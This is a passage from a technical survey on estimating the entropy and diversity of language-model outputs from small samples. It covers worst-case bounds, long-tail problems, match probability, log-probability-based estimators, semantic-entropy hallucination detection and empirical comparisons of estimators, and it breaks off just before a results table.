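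### The worst case for a known number of classes

More precise results exist when the number of possible classes is at most S, which this literature usually writes as k. Wu and Yang give the worst-case mean squared error for the plug-in estimate and for the best possible estimator, up to constant factors:

| Estimator | Worst-case mean squared error | Condition |
|---|---|---|
| Plug-in | (S/n)² + (ln S)²/n | n at least a constant times S |
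| Best possible | (S/(n ln S))² + (ln S)²/n | n at least a constant times S/ln S |

In each formula, the first term comes from bias and the second from random variation. With fewer draws than the condition requires, the worst-case error stays above a fixed amount however large n and S become.

Roland Dobrushin suggested in 1958 that estimating entropy, a single number, should be easier than estimating all S probabilities. *Estimating Entropy on m Bins Given Fewer Than m Samples* (Paninski, 2004) proved that a suitable estimator exists but did not construct one. *Estimating the Unseen* (Valiant and Valiant, 2015) describes a practical method that needs on the order of S/ln S draws, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

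Wu and Yang's estimator uses the plug-in formula with a bias correction for classes that appear often. For the others, it replaces −x ln x near zero with a polynomial of degree about ln S, which it can estimate without bias. A higher-degree polynomial would fit the curve better, but its large coefficients would magnify the random variation in the counts.

The proof that no estimator can do better uses the same idea. It constructs two families of distributions with different entropies whose class probabilities agree in the averages of their first several powers. With too few draws, samples from the two families look almost the same, so no estimator can reliably distinguish their entropies.

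These formulas are more useful for showing how the required number of samples grows with the number of classes than for choosing a sample size, because their constants are unspecified. Going from 1,000 classes to a million multiplies S/ln S by 500. For 1,000 classes, S/ln S is 145, but the theorem would be equally true with base-2 logarithms, which give 100. A real estimator could need several times more draws than either figure.

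Paninski's earlier limit on the plug-in bias, ln(1 + (S − 1)/n) for S classes and n draws, has explicit constants. It guarantees a bias below 0.1 nats with 29 draws for any distribution on four classes, and with 9,500 draws for any distribution on 1,000 classes. A researcher who counts a small, fixed set of final answers can use this guarantee.

A better estimator cannot make up for a very small sample. *Data Amplification* (2019) gives an estimator that does about as well with n draws as the plug-in estimate does with n ln n, and shows that no larger improvement is possible for all distributions. For ten draws, n ln n is only 23. There are S = 9.5 × 10⁹³ possible strings of twenty tokens, and even the best estimator needs on the order of S/ln S draws in the worst case, which is about 4 × 10⁹¹.

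A particular model's entropy may be far easier to estimate than the worst case, especially if a few answers have nearly all the probability, but a small sample cannot confirm this.

### A tail that fifty draws can miss

Suppose a model gives one answer with probability 0.99 and spreads the other 0.01 evenly over 10²⁰ strings. As in the earlier example with a million unusual answers, fifty draws miss all of these strings about 60% of the time. Each string has probability 10⁻²², so together they contribute 0.01 × ln(10²²), or 0.51 nats, to the total entropy of 0.52 nats.

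A second model also gives its main answer with probability 0.99 but puts the remaining 0.01 on a single string, so its entropy is 0.06 nats. Each model produces fifty identical answers about 60% of the time. When both do, an estimator that uses only the counts returns the same estimate for both models, so it is off by at least 0.23 nats for one of them.

This is the block construction of Antos and Kontoyiannis with a single block, and it is plausible for text. If a model usually gives a stock reply but 1% of the time writes 46 tokens with one nat of entropy per token, it has effectively about 10²⁰ rare replies. Longer replies make the problem worse. If a model writes a 1,000-token essay in one reply out of a thousand, again with one nat per token, the essays add one nat to its entropy, but most samples of fifty replies would not contain an essay.

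Taking 500 draws from the first model is enough to estimate the total probability of the rare strings, but not how many there are. The sample will contain about five of them, so the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass will be close to 1%. But those five would almost certainly all be different even if there were only 10,000 rare strings, in which case the rare strings would contribute just 0.14 nats to the entropy. If there were 10²⁰, finding a repeat among them would take more than a trillion draws.

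A Bayesian estimate has the same limitation. Fifty identical answers are equally probable under both models, so the sample leaves their relative probabilities exactly as the prior set them. The Pitman-Yor formula from the previous section shows how much this matters. With a concentration of 1, fifty identical answers give these estimates:

| Discount d | Average entropy after fifty identical answers (nats) |
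|---|---|
| 0 | 0.11 |
| 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 0.9 | 0.57 |

A 95% credible interval therefore depends on the tail the prior assumes. It contains the true entropy 95% of the time on average over distributions drawn from the prior, but it may nearly always miss for a particular model. *The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* notes that the optimality of Bayesian methods typically depends on the prior matching the true tail, which is unknown. Anyone who reports such an interval should also report the assumed tail.

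Counting coarser classes limits how much entropy the samples can miss. If they miss 1% of the probability, that 1% contributes at most 0.08 nats when there are 20 possible classes and at most 0.12 nats when there are 1,000.

### What a small sample can measure

A small sample can still give a lower limit on entropy without any assumption about the tail. The plug-in estimate is too low on average, and Antos and Kontoyiannis's inequality limits how far it is likely to rise above its average. For 100 draws, the margin is 1.13 nats at 95% confidence. In the example with 1,000 equally likely outputs, a plug-in estimate of 4.54 nats therefore gives a lower limit of 3.4 nats. No similar upper limit is possible, because the sample may have missed a long tail.

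Another option is to measure something easier than entropy. The *match probability* is the chance that two independent draws belong to the same class:

M = Σ pᵢ².

This is a polynomial of degree two, so two draws are enough for an unbiased estimate. With n draws, the estimate is the share of all pairs that match:

M̂ = Σ nᵢ(nᵢ − 1) / [n(n − 1)].

The fraction of pairs that match is an unbiased estimate of M, the probability that two independent draws match, because each pair matches with probability M. In the pet sample, 16 of the 45 pairs match, so the estimate is 0.356. Summing the squares of the observed shares would give 0.42. That method overestimates M on average because it also compares each draw with itself.

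The reciprocal, 1/M, is another effective number of outcomes, which ecologists call the *inverse Simpson index*. For equally likely classes, it equals the number of classes. The pet sample gives an estimate of 2.8, while the true value is 3.4 (M = 0.292). M̂ is unbiased but imprecise, with a standard deviation of about 0.14 for samples of ten from this distribution. Its reciprocal is biased, and is infinite if no pair in the sample matches.

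Unlike entropy, the match probability M can be estimated at a guaranteed rate. Antos and Kontoyiannis proved that the mean squared error of its plug-in estimate shrinks like 1/n for every distribution, including those with infinitely many classes. Rearranging 1% of a model's probability changes M by at most 0.02, because 98% of pairs do not involve that 1%, but it can change the entropy by any amount.

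When M is very small, a small absolute error can still be a large relative one. *Estimating Renyi Entropy of Discrete Distributions* (2014) shows that estimating −ln M to a fixed accuracy takes on the order of √S draws in the worst case. For a million classes, √S is 1,000, while S/ln S, the corresponding rate for entropy, is about 72,000, though both figures again omit unspecified constant factors. *Settling the Sample Complexity of Rényi Entropy Estimation* (2026) shows that an error of ε requires on the order of √S/ε² draws, so the advantage over entropy is greatest for rough estimates with many classes.

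If M is the chance that two draws match, −ln M is the *Rényi entropy* of order two. Order three uses the chance that three draws all match, order four uses the chance that four do, and so on. *Tight Sample Bounds for Rényi and Min-Entropy Estimation* (2026) analyses unbiased estimates of these probabilities. Fractional orders above one need almost as many draws as there are classes, because sums of fractional powers of the class probabilities are not polynomials.

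*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (Skobelev, Fithian and Han, 2026) compares the probability that two of a model's answers match with the probability that two human answers match. On survey questions, the median ratio of model to human match probability was between 1.6 and 2.9 for three of the four models before further training, so these models typically offered roughly a third to two thirds as many effective choices as people did.

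d'Aliberti, Abdulhai and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR*, apply the measure to problems with several correct solutions, using a program to identify which solution each answer contains. They report one minus the match probability among correct answers. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol answered 128 graph-colouring problems eight times each and was always correct, but 95.1% of pairs used the same colouring, which corresponds to an effective number of about 1.05. For smaller models, increasing the draws per problem from 8 to 32 changed the measure by at most 0.010. A count of distinct solutions would normally rise with the number of draws.

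The drawback of this stability is that rare outputs barely affect the match probability. An output with probability 0.01 contributes only 0.0001, and spreading that 0.01 over many strings makes the contribution even smaller. The two models with a main answer of probability 0.99 both have an inverse Simpson index of 1.02, while the exponentials of their entropies are 1.68 and 1.06. In the earlier pair, one model has 1,000 equally likely outputs and the other has half its probability on a million rare ones. Both have an inverse Simpson index of 1,000, but the exponentials of their entropies are 1,000 and about 32,000.

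The match probability M still gives a lower bound of −ln M on the entropy H. H is the average of −ln p, and by Jensen's inequality this is at least minus the logarithm of the average p, which is M. For the true pet probabilities, −ln M is 1.23 nats and H is 1.69 nats. The gap is large when rare outputs account for much of the variety.

For some purposes, those rare outputs matter most. *Language Models are Lazy Poets* (2026) examined about 1.1 million poems from 16 open-weight models. The models often repeated themselves on common forms and topics, but also produced novel poems, which measures of homogeneity often obscure. Researchers can learn a good deal about what a model usually writes from matching pairs in a small sample, but to learn what it can write, they need many more draws, or prompts that make unusual outputs more likely.

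## What changes when the model's own probabilities are available

The methods so far estimate probabilities from counts. Some services and all open-weight models also give the log-probability of each sampled string. Entropy is the average negative log-probability, so researchers can use these values to estimate the entropy over strings directly, though the entropy over meanings remains difficult to estimate.

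### Averaging the log-probabilities

The simplest estimate averages minus the log-probability over the n strings drawn:

Ĥ = −(1/n) Σ ln p(yⱼ),

where yⱼ is the j-th string and a string that appears twice counts twice. Each term has an expected value of exactly H, so the estimate is unbiased for any sample size, including one. If a model has 1,000 equally likely outputs, any single draw has probability 0.001 and gives 6.91 nats, the exact entropy. The plug-in estimate from 100 draws averaged only 4.54.

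This does not contradict the proof that no estimator is unbiased for every distribution, which covers only estimators based solely on which outputs appeared. Such an estimator must return the same number for the same sample, whatever the model. Here the estimator also uses the model's −ln p for each string, so the same string can give different numbers for different models.

An unbiased estimate can still be far off. If each pet in the earlier example has one fixed wording, the ten replies give an average of 1.33 nats, while the true entropy is 1.69 nats. The estimate's standard deviation for samples of ten is 0.35 nats, so an error of this size is common.

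Rare strings can make the estimate much more erratic. Take the earlier model that gives one answer with probability 0.99 and spreads the rest over 10²⁰ strings, with a true entropy of 0.52 nats. Each draw of the common answer adds 0.01 nats to the sum being averaged, and each draw of a rare string adds 50.7. About 60% of samples of fifty contain no rare string and give an estimate of 0.01 nats, while the others give at least 1.02. No sample of fifty therefore gives an estimate near the true value, although the estimates average to it over many samples. Reducing the standard deviation to 0.05 nats would take about 10,000 draws.

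Adding up the probabilities of the distinct strings in such a sample gives its coverage exactly, so a researcher who has seen only the common answer knows that unseen strings account for the other 1% of the probability. Seeing even one rare string, with probability 10⁻²², would also suggest that the tail contains an enormous number of strings.

### Using the whole next-token distribution

The simple average uses only the probability of the sampled token from each next-token distribution. In *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models*, Amini, Vieira and Cotterell (2025) use the whole distribution to estimate the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between two models. The same idea applies to entropy.

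The log-probability of a string is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, including the one that ends the text. Given the text so far, the expected value of the next token's negative log-probability is the entropy of the next-token distribution, which the researcher can calculate exactly by summing over the vocabulary. The new estimate replaces each token's negative log-probability with this entropy, adds up the entropies along each sampled string, and averages the totals. It stays unbiased because each entropy has the same expected value as the term it replaces. Statisticians call this *Rao-Blackwellisation*.

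Amini and colleagues tested this method on a small model, GPT-2, before and after training it to write positive film reviews. They used 512 prompts with 4,000 samples each. Both methods gave a KL divergence of 6.76, but this one reduced the standard deviation from 0.16 to 0.11 with one sample per prompt and from 0.05 to 0.03 with ten. It adds little computation because the model has already produced the next-token distributions. However, it needs each full distribution, so it does not work with a service that returns only the log-probability of the chosen token.

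At each token position, the new estimate's variance is never higher than that of the simple average. According to their theorem, the same holds for the total, but this is not always true. Suppose a model has three equally likely replies: "cat", "gold" followed by "fish", and "gold" followed by "finch". The simple average is always exactly ln 3, or 1.10 nats. The first token has an entropy of 0.64 nats, and the token after "gold" has an entropy of 0.69. The new estimate from one reply is therefore 0.64 nats for "cat" and 1.33 for the other two, which is right on average but has a higher variance. A similar example works for the KL divergence. The gain in the GPT-2 experiment is real, but researchers should check that they get it in their own data.

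The technique also does little to help with rare, long replies. Suppose a model gives a stock reply 99% of the time and otherwise writes 46 tokens with one nat of entropy each. The entropy of the first token includes the choice between the two, which adds 0.06 nats, but the 46 nats from the long reply enter the estimate only when a long reply is sampled.

### Matching the probabilities to the sampling settings

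The log-probabilities must come from the distribution that produced the strings, after temperature and truncation. A service may instead report log-probabilities from before those steps. The average negative log-probability then estimates a cross-entropy, which equals the true entropy plus the KL divergence between the two distributions. The estimate is therefore too high on average unless the two distributions are identical.

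The customer-support program with four actions shows the size of the error when a researcher uses log-probabilities from temperature 1 without truncation:

| Actual sampling settings | True entropy (nats) | Average with the wrong log-probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0.5 | 0.48 | 0.62 |
| Temperature 2 | 1.24 | 1.34 |
| Temperature 1, top-k with k = 2 | 0.55 | 0.73 |

These errors are for a single choice. In a long answer they add up token by token. Truncation also requires rescaling at every step.

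When calculating a response's probability, it is easy to forget the token that ends the response. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* reports that the code from the semantic entropy study by Farquhar and colleagues did not store this token's probability, so the probabilities of the distinct strings sometimes added up to more than one. Correct probabilities can never do so, which makes such a total a useful warning sign.

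### Why meanings are still difficult

The average log-probability estimates the entropy over strings, which reflects variety in both meaning and wording. Applying the same formula to meanings requires the probability of each meaning, which is the sum of the probabilities of all its wordings. A sample usually contains only a few of those wordings.

A common substitute adds up the probabilities of the distinct strings observed in each meaning group, divides by the total so that they sum to one, and computes the entropy of the result. Dividing discards the most useful information, which is how much probability the sample missed. In the pet sample, the four observed pets have probabilities of 0.5, 0.15, 0.1 and 0.05, which total 0.8. Rescaling turns them into 0.625, 0.1875, 0.125 and 0.0625, with an entropy of 1.04 nats. This is lower than the plug-in estimate of 1.09 and much lower than the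 true 1.69, because rescaling assigns the missing 0.2 to pets already seen.

Many researchers also replace each string's probability with the geometric mean of its token probabilities, so that long answers do not receive tiny weights. This *length normalisation* gives a two-token answer and a twenty-token answer the same weight if every token has probability 0.5, although the shorter answer is about 260,000 times as likely. The resulting entropy may be a useful score, but it no longer estimates the entropy of the model's output distribution.

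### Combining counts with probability bounds

*Hallucination Detection on a Budget*, by Kamil Ciosek, Nicolò Felicioni and Sina Ghiassian, uses the string probabilities without rescaling them. It starts with a Dirichlet prior that gives each meaning half a pseudo-count, then adds the observed counts to get the posterior.

The string probabilities then rule out part of this posterior. A meaning must be at least as probable as all of its distinct observed wordings together, so

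bⱼ ≥ Σ p(s), summed over the distinct observed strings s with meaning j,

where bⱼ is the probability of meaning j. The method discards every candidate distribution that breaks one of these bounds. No simple formula gives the average entropy of those that remain, so the software draws candidates evenly from the permitted region, weights each by its Dirichlet density and averages their entropies. This costs almost nothing compared with sampling another answer from the language model.

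For the pets, the bounds account for 0.8 of the probability and leave 0.2 to distribute. The entropy must lie between 0.91 and 1.69 nats if there are ten possible pets, and between 0.91 and 2.71 nats if there are 1,000. From the counts alone, the Dirichlet prior with half a pseudo-count gave 6.17 nats for 1,000 possible pets, so the bounds remove most of the error caused by a poor guess at the number of classes.

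String probabilities also make a single answer informative, because a meaning is at least as probable as any one of its wordings. Suppose there are two possible meanings and the model gives one answer. The entropy estimate from the count alone is 0.39 nats, whichever meaning the answer has. If the string has probability 0.8, the estimate falls to 0.21. A probability of 0.01 would hardly change it, since the meaning might have thousands of other wordings. The bound is therefore most useful for short factual answers. A 100-token reply with one nat of entropy per token typically has a probability of about 10⁻⁴³, which is too small to affect the estimate noticeably.

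The number of possible meanings, K, is unknown, so the method learns a distribution for it from other prompts. Ciosek and colleagues sampled 100 answers to each of 200 training questions and recorded how often each number of meanings occurred. For a new question, the method drops values of K smaller than the number of meanings already seen, then averages the entropy estimate over the rest. As with PYM, the posterior variance includes both the uncertainty at each value of K and the variation in the estimate between values.

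The method keeps sampling until this variance falls below a chosen threshold, so it samples more answers for uncertain questions than for easy ones. The threshold limits uncertainty under the assumed prior, but it doesn't limit the actual error. Sampling may stop too early if answers to the training questions have few possible meanings and answers to the new question have many. When comparing a base model with a fine-tuned one, a shared prior for K may suit only one of them, while separate priors build part of the expected difference into the estimates.

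### What the detection results show

Ciosek and colleagues tested the method with Llama-2-7b-chat, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small. The questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions (general knowledge), SQuAD (reading comprehension) and SVAMP (arithmetic word problems), with 800 kept for testing for each combination of model and question set. They sampled the answer to be judged at temperature 0.1 and the answers for the entropy estimate at temperature 1. They counted an answer as a hallucination if it shared too few words with the reference answer.

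They scored each method by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen hallucination receives a higher entropy estimate than a randomly chosen correct answer. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The published version reports that the Bayesian method needed only 53% as many samples as the method of Farquhar and colleagues to reach the same AUROC. An earlier preprint put the figure at 59%. Averaged over its twelve combinations of model and question set, the preprint's results for fixed sample sizes are:

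| Answers per question | Bayesian | Plug-in | Rescaled string probabilities | Rescaled, with length normalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.75 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 0.68 |
| 5 | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.74 | 0.77 |

The Bayesian estimate's advantage is clear with one or two answers and small with five. With nine, the plug-in estimate scored slightly higher for Mistral on TriviaQA (0.704 against 0.698), though the difference is within the error bars. Two baselines that do not use entropy were also competitive for Mistral. With two answers, asking the model whether its answer was true beat the Bayesian estimate on Natural Questions (0.731 against 0.705), and the log-probability of a low-temperature answer beat it on SQuAD (0.698 against 0.667).

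These AUROC results do not measure how accurate the entropy estimates are. AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so adding two nats to every estimate, or doubling them all, would leave it unchanged. In the table, length normalisation improves detection with five answers even though it replaces the probabilities with numbers that do not describe the model's distribution. String probabilities may also help predict errors for reasons unrelated to estimating entropy. A researcher who wants to know whether fine-tuning halved the effective number of meanings needs accurate entropy values, and the paper does not compare its estimates with known entropies. The next section covers comparisons of that kind by McCabe and colleagues.

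### What log-probability studies have found about diversity

Several studies from 2025 and 2026 use log-probabilities to compare models before and after fine-tuning. *LLM Probability Concentration* (2025) measures the *branching factor*, which is the exponential of the entropy per token and represents the effective number of continuations at each step. Training a model to follow instructions and match human preferences typically divided the branching factor by two to five, and could lower it from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response.

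A reduction of that size is too large to dismiss as sampling error, and repeated over twenty tokens it would remove 14 to 32 nats of string entropy. But string entropy depends on exact wording, so a model that has learned to open every reply with the same polite phrase would have a branching factor near one at the start, whatever it went on to say.

Length also complicates the comparison. If a base model writes 50 tokens with one nat each and its fine-tuned version writes 200 tokens with 0.4 nats each, the entropy per token falls by 60% while the total rises from 50 to 80 nats. Cheng, Tian and Xu (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance*, therefore measure the total, which they call *canopy entropy*. They prove that the expected sum of next-token entropies, including the choice of when to stop, equals the entropy of the complete output under the chosen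 sampling settings. The estimator based on next-token entropies targets the same quantity. This total equals the entropy of the length plus the entropy of the content given the length.

Cheng and colleagues compared several model families on sentence completion, mathematics, coding and stories. Fine-tuning generally lowered entropy, both per token and over whole responses, by amounts that varied greatly between tasks. In the base models, longer responses often had less entropy per token. After fine-tuning, the correlation between length and entropy per token mostly moved from negative towards positive. The correlation between entropy per token and semantic diversity also nearly tripled, after controlling for length, prompt, task and model family.

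The results support the claim that entropy per token predicts semantic diversity better in fine-tuned models. The paper goes further and concludes that fine-tuning reorganises uncertainty into more meaningful variation, but a correlation can triple while the diversity itself falls. The results do give a reason not to infer a loss of semantic diversity directly from a loss of token entropy, since the relationship between the two differs before and after fine-tuning.

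Khoriaty, Williams-King and Feng (2026), in *I've Seen How This Goes*, take the probabilities from a separate base model instead of the model being tested, so their method also works when a service returns only text. The scoring model reads several responses to the same prompt one after another. If they resemble each other, the earlier ones make the later ones easier to predict. The *Decan* score is

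D = C × aₙ,

where aₙ is the surprise of the last response given all the others, in bits per byte, averaged over different orders. The factor C is 2 to the power of minus the average surprise of the responses when the model reads each one alone. It keeps random text from scoring highly.

The best threshold on the score correctly classified 84.6% of sets of human-written story continuations labelled as high or low in diversity, compared with 89.7% for a method based on sentence embeddings. This was the score's best result among the labelled datasets. Artificial examples were less reassuring because scrambled text scored higher than coherent text. With Qwen2.5-3B as the scoring model, ten responses of three scrambled types scored 0.29, while ten coherent responses of three types scored 0.19.

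Khoriaty and colleagues then applied the score to OLMo-2-7B, whose developers released a checkpoint after each stage of training. They drew ten responses to each of 300 prompts at temperature 1. The base model had the highest score, which fell after supervised fine-tuning, again after training on preferred answers, and again after reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers.

The steady fall is evidence of narrowing, but the score depends both on how alike the responses are and on how surprising each one is on its own. If responses have nothing in common, aₙ equals their individual surprise h, and the score is h × 2^(−h). That gives 0.50 for text with one bit of surprise per byte and 0.43 for text with 0.7 bits. Plainer writing can therefore lower the score even when the responses are no more alike. Reporting how much the earlier responses reduce the surprise of the last one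 would help to separate the two effects.

All these comparisons treat the base model as the reference, but its own entropy may be wrong. *On the Entropy Calibration of Language Models* (2025) compares a model's entropy, which is the average of minus its log-probability on text it generates, with its log loss, which is the same average on human text. The model is *calibrated* if the two are equal. The paper describes earlier results in which they matched near the start of a generated text, but the entropy per token rose as the text grew longer. It attributes the rise mainly to accumulating errors. If so, part of the entropy that a base model loses in fine-tuning may have come from these errors.

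In *Do Large Language Models Capture the Diversity in their Training Data?*, Wu and Farnia (2026) compared outputs with training data for the OLMo, Pythia and GPT-Neo families, whose training data are public. Given the same context, the outputs had lower entropy than the training data at every model size, text length and decoding strategy they tried. Fine-tuning cannot explain the whole gap, because Pythia and GPT-Neo are base models. Wu and Farnia propose generating several outputs for each input and reweighting them to recover some of the missing variety.

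The two findings cannot both hold for the same model, text and definition of entropy. Log loss equals the entropy of the real text plus a KL divergence, so a model whose entropy exceeds its log loss must have more entropy than the text. The studies may have used different models or text lengths, or measured different quantities. Wu and Farnia's reweighting uses a *matrix entropy*, which depends on how similar the outputs are. Long outputs that drift into errors in the same way can have high string entropy and still resemble one another.

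## Comparisons on text and on language-model answers

Checking the accuracy of an entropy estimate requires the true entropy. Researchers can compute it exactly for a simulated distribution, though that distribution may not resemble text. They can also compute it for a large body of text by treating its word frequencies as the true probabilities. The true entropy over the meanings of a language model's answers is unknown, so researchers use an estimate from a larger sample instead.

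### Word frequencies in five languages

Arora and colleagues built a test from word counts in English, German, Dutch, Mongolian and Tagalog. They kept the frequent words, rescaled their counts to sum to one, and treated the result as the true distribution. They then drew 100 samples of each size and compared the plug-in estimate with six alternatives: Miller-Madow, the jackknife, Chao-Shen, NSB, a Dirichlet prior with fixed pseudo-counts, and Horvitz-Thompson weighting without Chao-Shen's shrinking step. The same method had both the lowest bias and the lowest squared error in every case:

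| Draws | English | German | Dutch | Mongolian | Tagalog |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Horvitz-Thompson | Horvitz-Thompson | Horvitz-Thompson | NSB | Horvitz-Thompson |
| 1,000 | Horvitz-Thompson | Horvitz-Thompson | Horvitz-Thompson | Horvitz-Thompson | Horvitz-Thompson |
| 10,000 | NSB | NSB | NSB | NSB | NSB |
| 100,000 | NSB | Chao-Shen | Chao-Shen | NSB | NSB |

Horvitz-Thompson weighting probably did well in small samples because two errors offset each other. The observed shares already add up to one, and the weights increase the contribution of rare words, so the weighted shares add up to more than one. In a small sample, this excess roughly makes up for the many words the sample missed. In a larger sample, the missing words matter less, but the excess remains because text contains many words that appear only once. If such words make up 15% of a sample of 10,000, the weights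 add 0.8 nats for them alone. The method's bias eventually exceeded that of the plug-in estimate, which every other method beat at every sample size.

The paper's introduction recommends Chao-Shen for very small samples, although Horvitz-Thompson performed best on the real word counts. The recommendation fits the simulations better. Chao-Shen had the lowest error with ten draws from random distributions on 100 or 1,000 classes, though the best estimator varied from case to case when there were ten or fewer classes.

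Dropping the rare words gave the test a finite vocabulary, but it also removed part of the long tail that makes the entropy of real text difficult to estimate. The comparison did not include PYM, which was designed for such tails.

### Two published effects that shrank

Arora and colleagues also repeated two published analyses to see whether a better estimator would change the results. The first, by Adina Williams and colleagues (2021), measured how strongly the grammatical gender of inanimate nouns is associated with the adjectives that modify them. The measure was mutual information, calculated as the entropy of one variable minus its entropy once the other is known. The second entropy is estimated from smaller groups of data, so the plug-in method usually underestimates it by more than the first, which makes the mutual information too high.

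The table gives the mutual information as a percentage of its maximum possible value:

| Language | Sample size | Plug-in | Chao-Shen | NSB |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 21,408 | 20.5% | 15.2% | 10.5% |
| Italian | 16,856 | 20.0% | 15.6% | 11.4% |
| Polish | 15,525 | 30.5% | 23.5% | 17.1% |
| Croatian | 13,856 | 31.4% | 26.0% | 19.1% |
| Portuguese | 7,409 | 27.6% | 20.8% | 14.2% |
| Greek | 3,305 | 41.6% | 33.2% | 27.0% |
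| Arabic | 2,483 | 45.3% | 38.5% | 34.8% |

The paper describes the NSB result as nearly half the plug-in result in all seven languages. That is about right for Spanish, Italian, Polish and Portuguese, but the reduction was 39% for Croatian, 35% for Greek and 23% for Arabic. Greek and Arabic have the smallest samples and the largest remaining effects. The languages may really differ, but I would expect the same pattern if NSB had removed only part of the bias.

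The association remained statistically significant in five of the seven languages, including all four from the original study. The fixed Dirichlet prior increased the estimate in six languages, so switching to a Bayesian method was not enough by itself to reduce it.

The second analysis, by Arya McCarthy and colleagues (2020), compared how different languages divide basic vocabulary into genders. Using NSB lowered the estimated mutual information between Croatian and Slovak from 0.54 to 0.46, but the same pairs of languages stayed significant and the family trees did not change. The significance test shuffled the data 1,000 times. This removes any real association but keeps the sample size and frequencies, so estimates from the shuffled data have a similar bias. The test can therefore detect a real association even when the estimate of its size is much too large.

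### A comparison that includes PYM

*The Harmonic Entropy Estimator* proposes a small change to the plug-in formula. It replaces the logarithms with the sums h(m) = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/m, where h(0) = 0:

Ĥ = (1/n) Σ [h(n − 1) − h(mⱼ − 1)].

Here mⱼ is the number of times the class of the j-th draw appears in the sample. For the ten pet suggestions, the formula gives 1.26 nats, close to the Miller-Madow estimate of 1.24.

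The advantage of the change is an exact formula for the bias, which is minus the sum of Mₖ/k over all k from n upwards, where Mₖ is the average missing mass after k draws. The estimate is therefore always too low on average, but by less than the plug-in estimate. With 200 draws from 500 equally likely classes, the harmonic estimate is 0.70 nats too low on average, Miller-Madow 0.76 and plug-in 1.17.

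The paper compares these three methods with PYM and a minimax method. The minimax method is designed to minimize the worst-case error and, like Wu and Yang's estimator, uses a polynomial for rare classes. The samples ranged from 200 to 2,000 draws, with 100 data sets for each size.

| Distribution | True entropy (nats) | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Five classes | 1.33 | All methods performed similarly |
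| 500 equally likely classes | 6.21 | The minimax method was best in small samples; the harmonic estimate later overtook it |
| Geometric, with an exponentially falling tail | 3.25 | All methods except plug-in performed similarly |
| Probability proportional to 1/rank² | 1.64 | All were too low on average; PYM was closest and plug-in furthest |

The last row supports PYM on a power-law tail, where it should do well. But the smallest sample had 200 draws, twenty times the number of answers usually sampled from a language model, and the comparison used no text.

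### *Moby Dick* with the vocabulary known

Ma and Yang (2025), in *Nonparametric Inference on Unlabeled Histograms*, fit a prior to the counts instead of choosing one. They assume a number of classes, k, including those with a count of zero, and find the mixture of class probabilities that makes the whole list of counts most likely. The entropy estimate is k times the average of −p ln p over that mixture. Every local optimum of the fitting problem is also a global optimum, so standard software can solve it.

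For the earlier sample of 100 draws, with 90 singletons and five doubletons, the best fit is about 966 equally likely classes, which gives an entropy of 6.87 nats. Increasing k beyond that only adds classes with zero probability. The estimate is very accurate if the sample came from the model with 1,000 equally likely outputs. If it came from the model with a million rare outputs, the estimate is 3.5 nats too low, about the same error as Chao-Shen's.

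Ma and Yang tested their method on words drawn at random from *Moby Dick*, which by their count has 210,321 words, 16,509 of them distinct. They repeated the test 50 times at each sample size. They compared their method with the plug-in estimate, Miller-Madow and several methods designed for large numbers of classes, but not with NSB or PYM. Their method was especially accurate for samples of 10 to 1,000 words, where the other methods had larger errors.

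The reference value was the entropy of the word frequencies in the full novel, which is the exact answer for sampling words from this one book. The entropy of the vocabulary that Melville might have used is a different quantity and a closer analogy to a language model, but Archer and colleagues could not determine it precisely even with the whole novel.

Ma and Yang also set k to the full novel's vocabulary size. A researcher who has only 100 words would not know this number, and nobody has an equivalent for a language model. Ma and Yang offer a version that estimates k from the sample. In simulations with 500 classes, it came close to the version given the true number, but they did not report using it on the novel.

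### Ten draws from known distributions

McCabe and Huang tested samples of the size that language-model researchers actually use. They drew ten items from each of their 72 simulated distributions, 1,000 times over, and compared SENECA with seven other methods. The distributions came from eight families, with nine numbers of classes in each. This table gives the root-mean-square error in nats, averaged over the cases with 20 to 50 classes:

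| Family | Plug-in | Grassberger | Chao-Shen | SENECA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally likely classes | 1.39 | 0.66 | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Random (Dirichlet, a = 1) | 1.15 | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Random (Dirichlet, a = 0.5) | 1.01 | 0.52 | 0.63 | 0.50 |
| Zipf, proportional to 1/rank | 1.10 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.60 |
| Zipf, proportional to 1/rank^1.5 | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

SENECA had the lowest error in all eight families when there were more classes than draws. With ten or fewer classes, the methods' errors were much closer. When the classes were equally likely, for example, the error was 0.33 nats for plug-in and 0.25 for SENECA.

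SENECA's lead over Chao-Shen nearly disappears on the steepest Zipf distribution, partly because samples without repeats are so rare there. With 50 classes, the most common class has 43% of the probability, so ten draws are almost never all different. With 50 equally likely classes, ten draws are all different 38% of the time. In those samples, SENECA's estimate of about 4.12 nats is closer to the true entropy of 3.91 than the patched Chao-Shen formula's 4.82.

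An error of 0.49 nats is still large. It is a factor of 1.6 in the effective number of outcomes, so a true value of 20 could easily come out as 12 or 33. The test also suits SENECA's default limit of 35 classes, since no distribution in this table had more than 50. If ten draws from 1,000 equally likely classes were all different, the same estimate of 4.12 nats would be 2.8 nats too low.

McCabe and Huang also used records of insects caught at tropical sites, treating each of 58 collections as a complete population with a known entropy. With samples of 10 to 50 insects, SENECA ranked highest overall, followed by Chao-Shen and a later method from Chao's group. This is useful evidence because the distributions come from field data, although none had more than 67 species.

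### Ten answers against a hundred

McCabe and colleagues tested entropy estimates on answers from five instruction-tuned language models, with between 3.8 and 12 billion parameters, to four sets of questions. Questions in HotpotQA and SQuAD 2.0 mostly have one right answer. Those in BioASQ, a biomedical set, have up to 15 reference answers each. POTATO, which McCabe and colleagues created, has 131 questions with up to 722 right answers each. They estimated the entropy over meanings from ten answers and compared it with a reference value from 100.

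The table shows the mean squared error for Mistral-7B:

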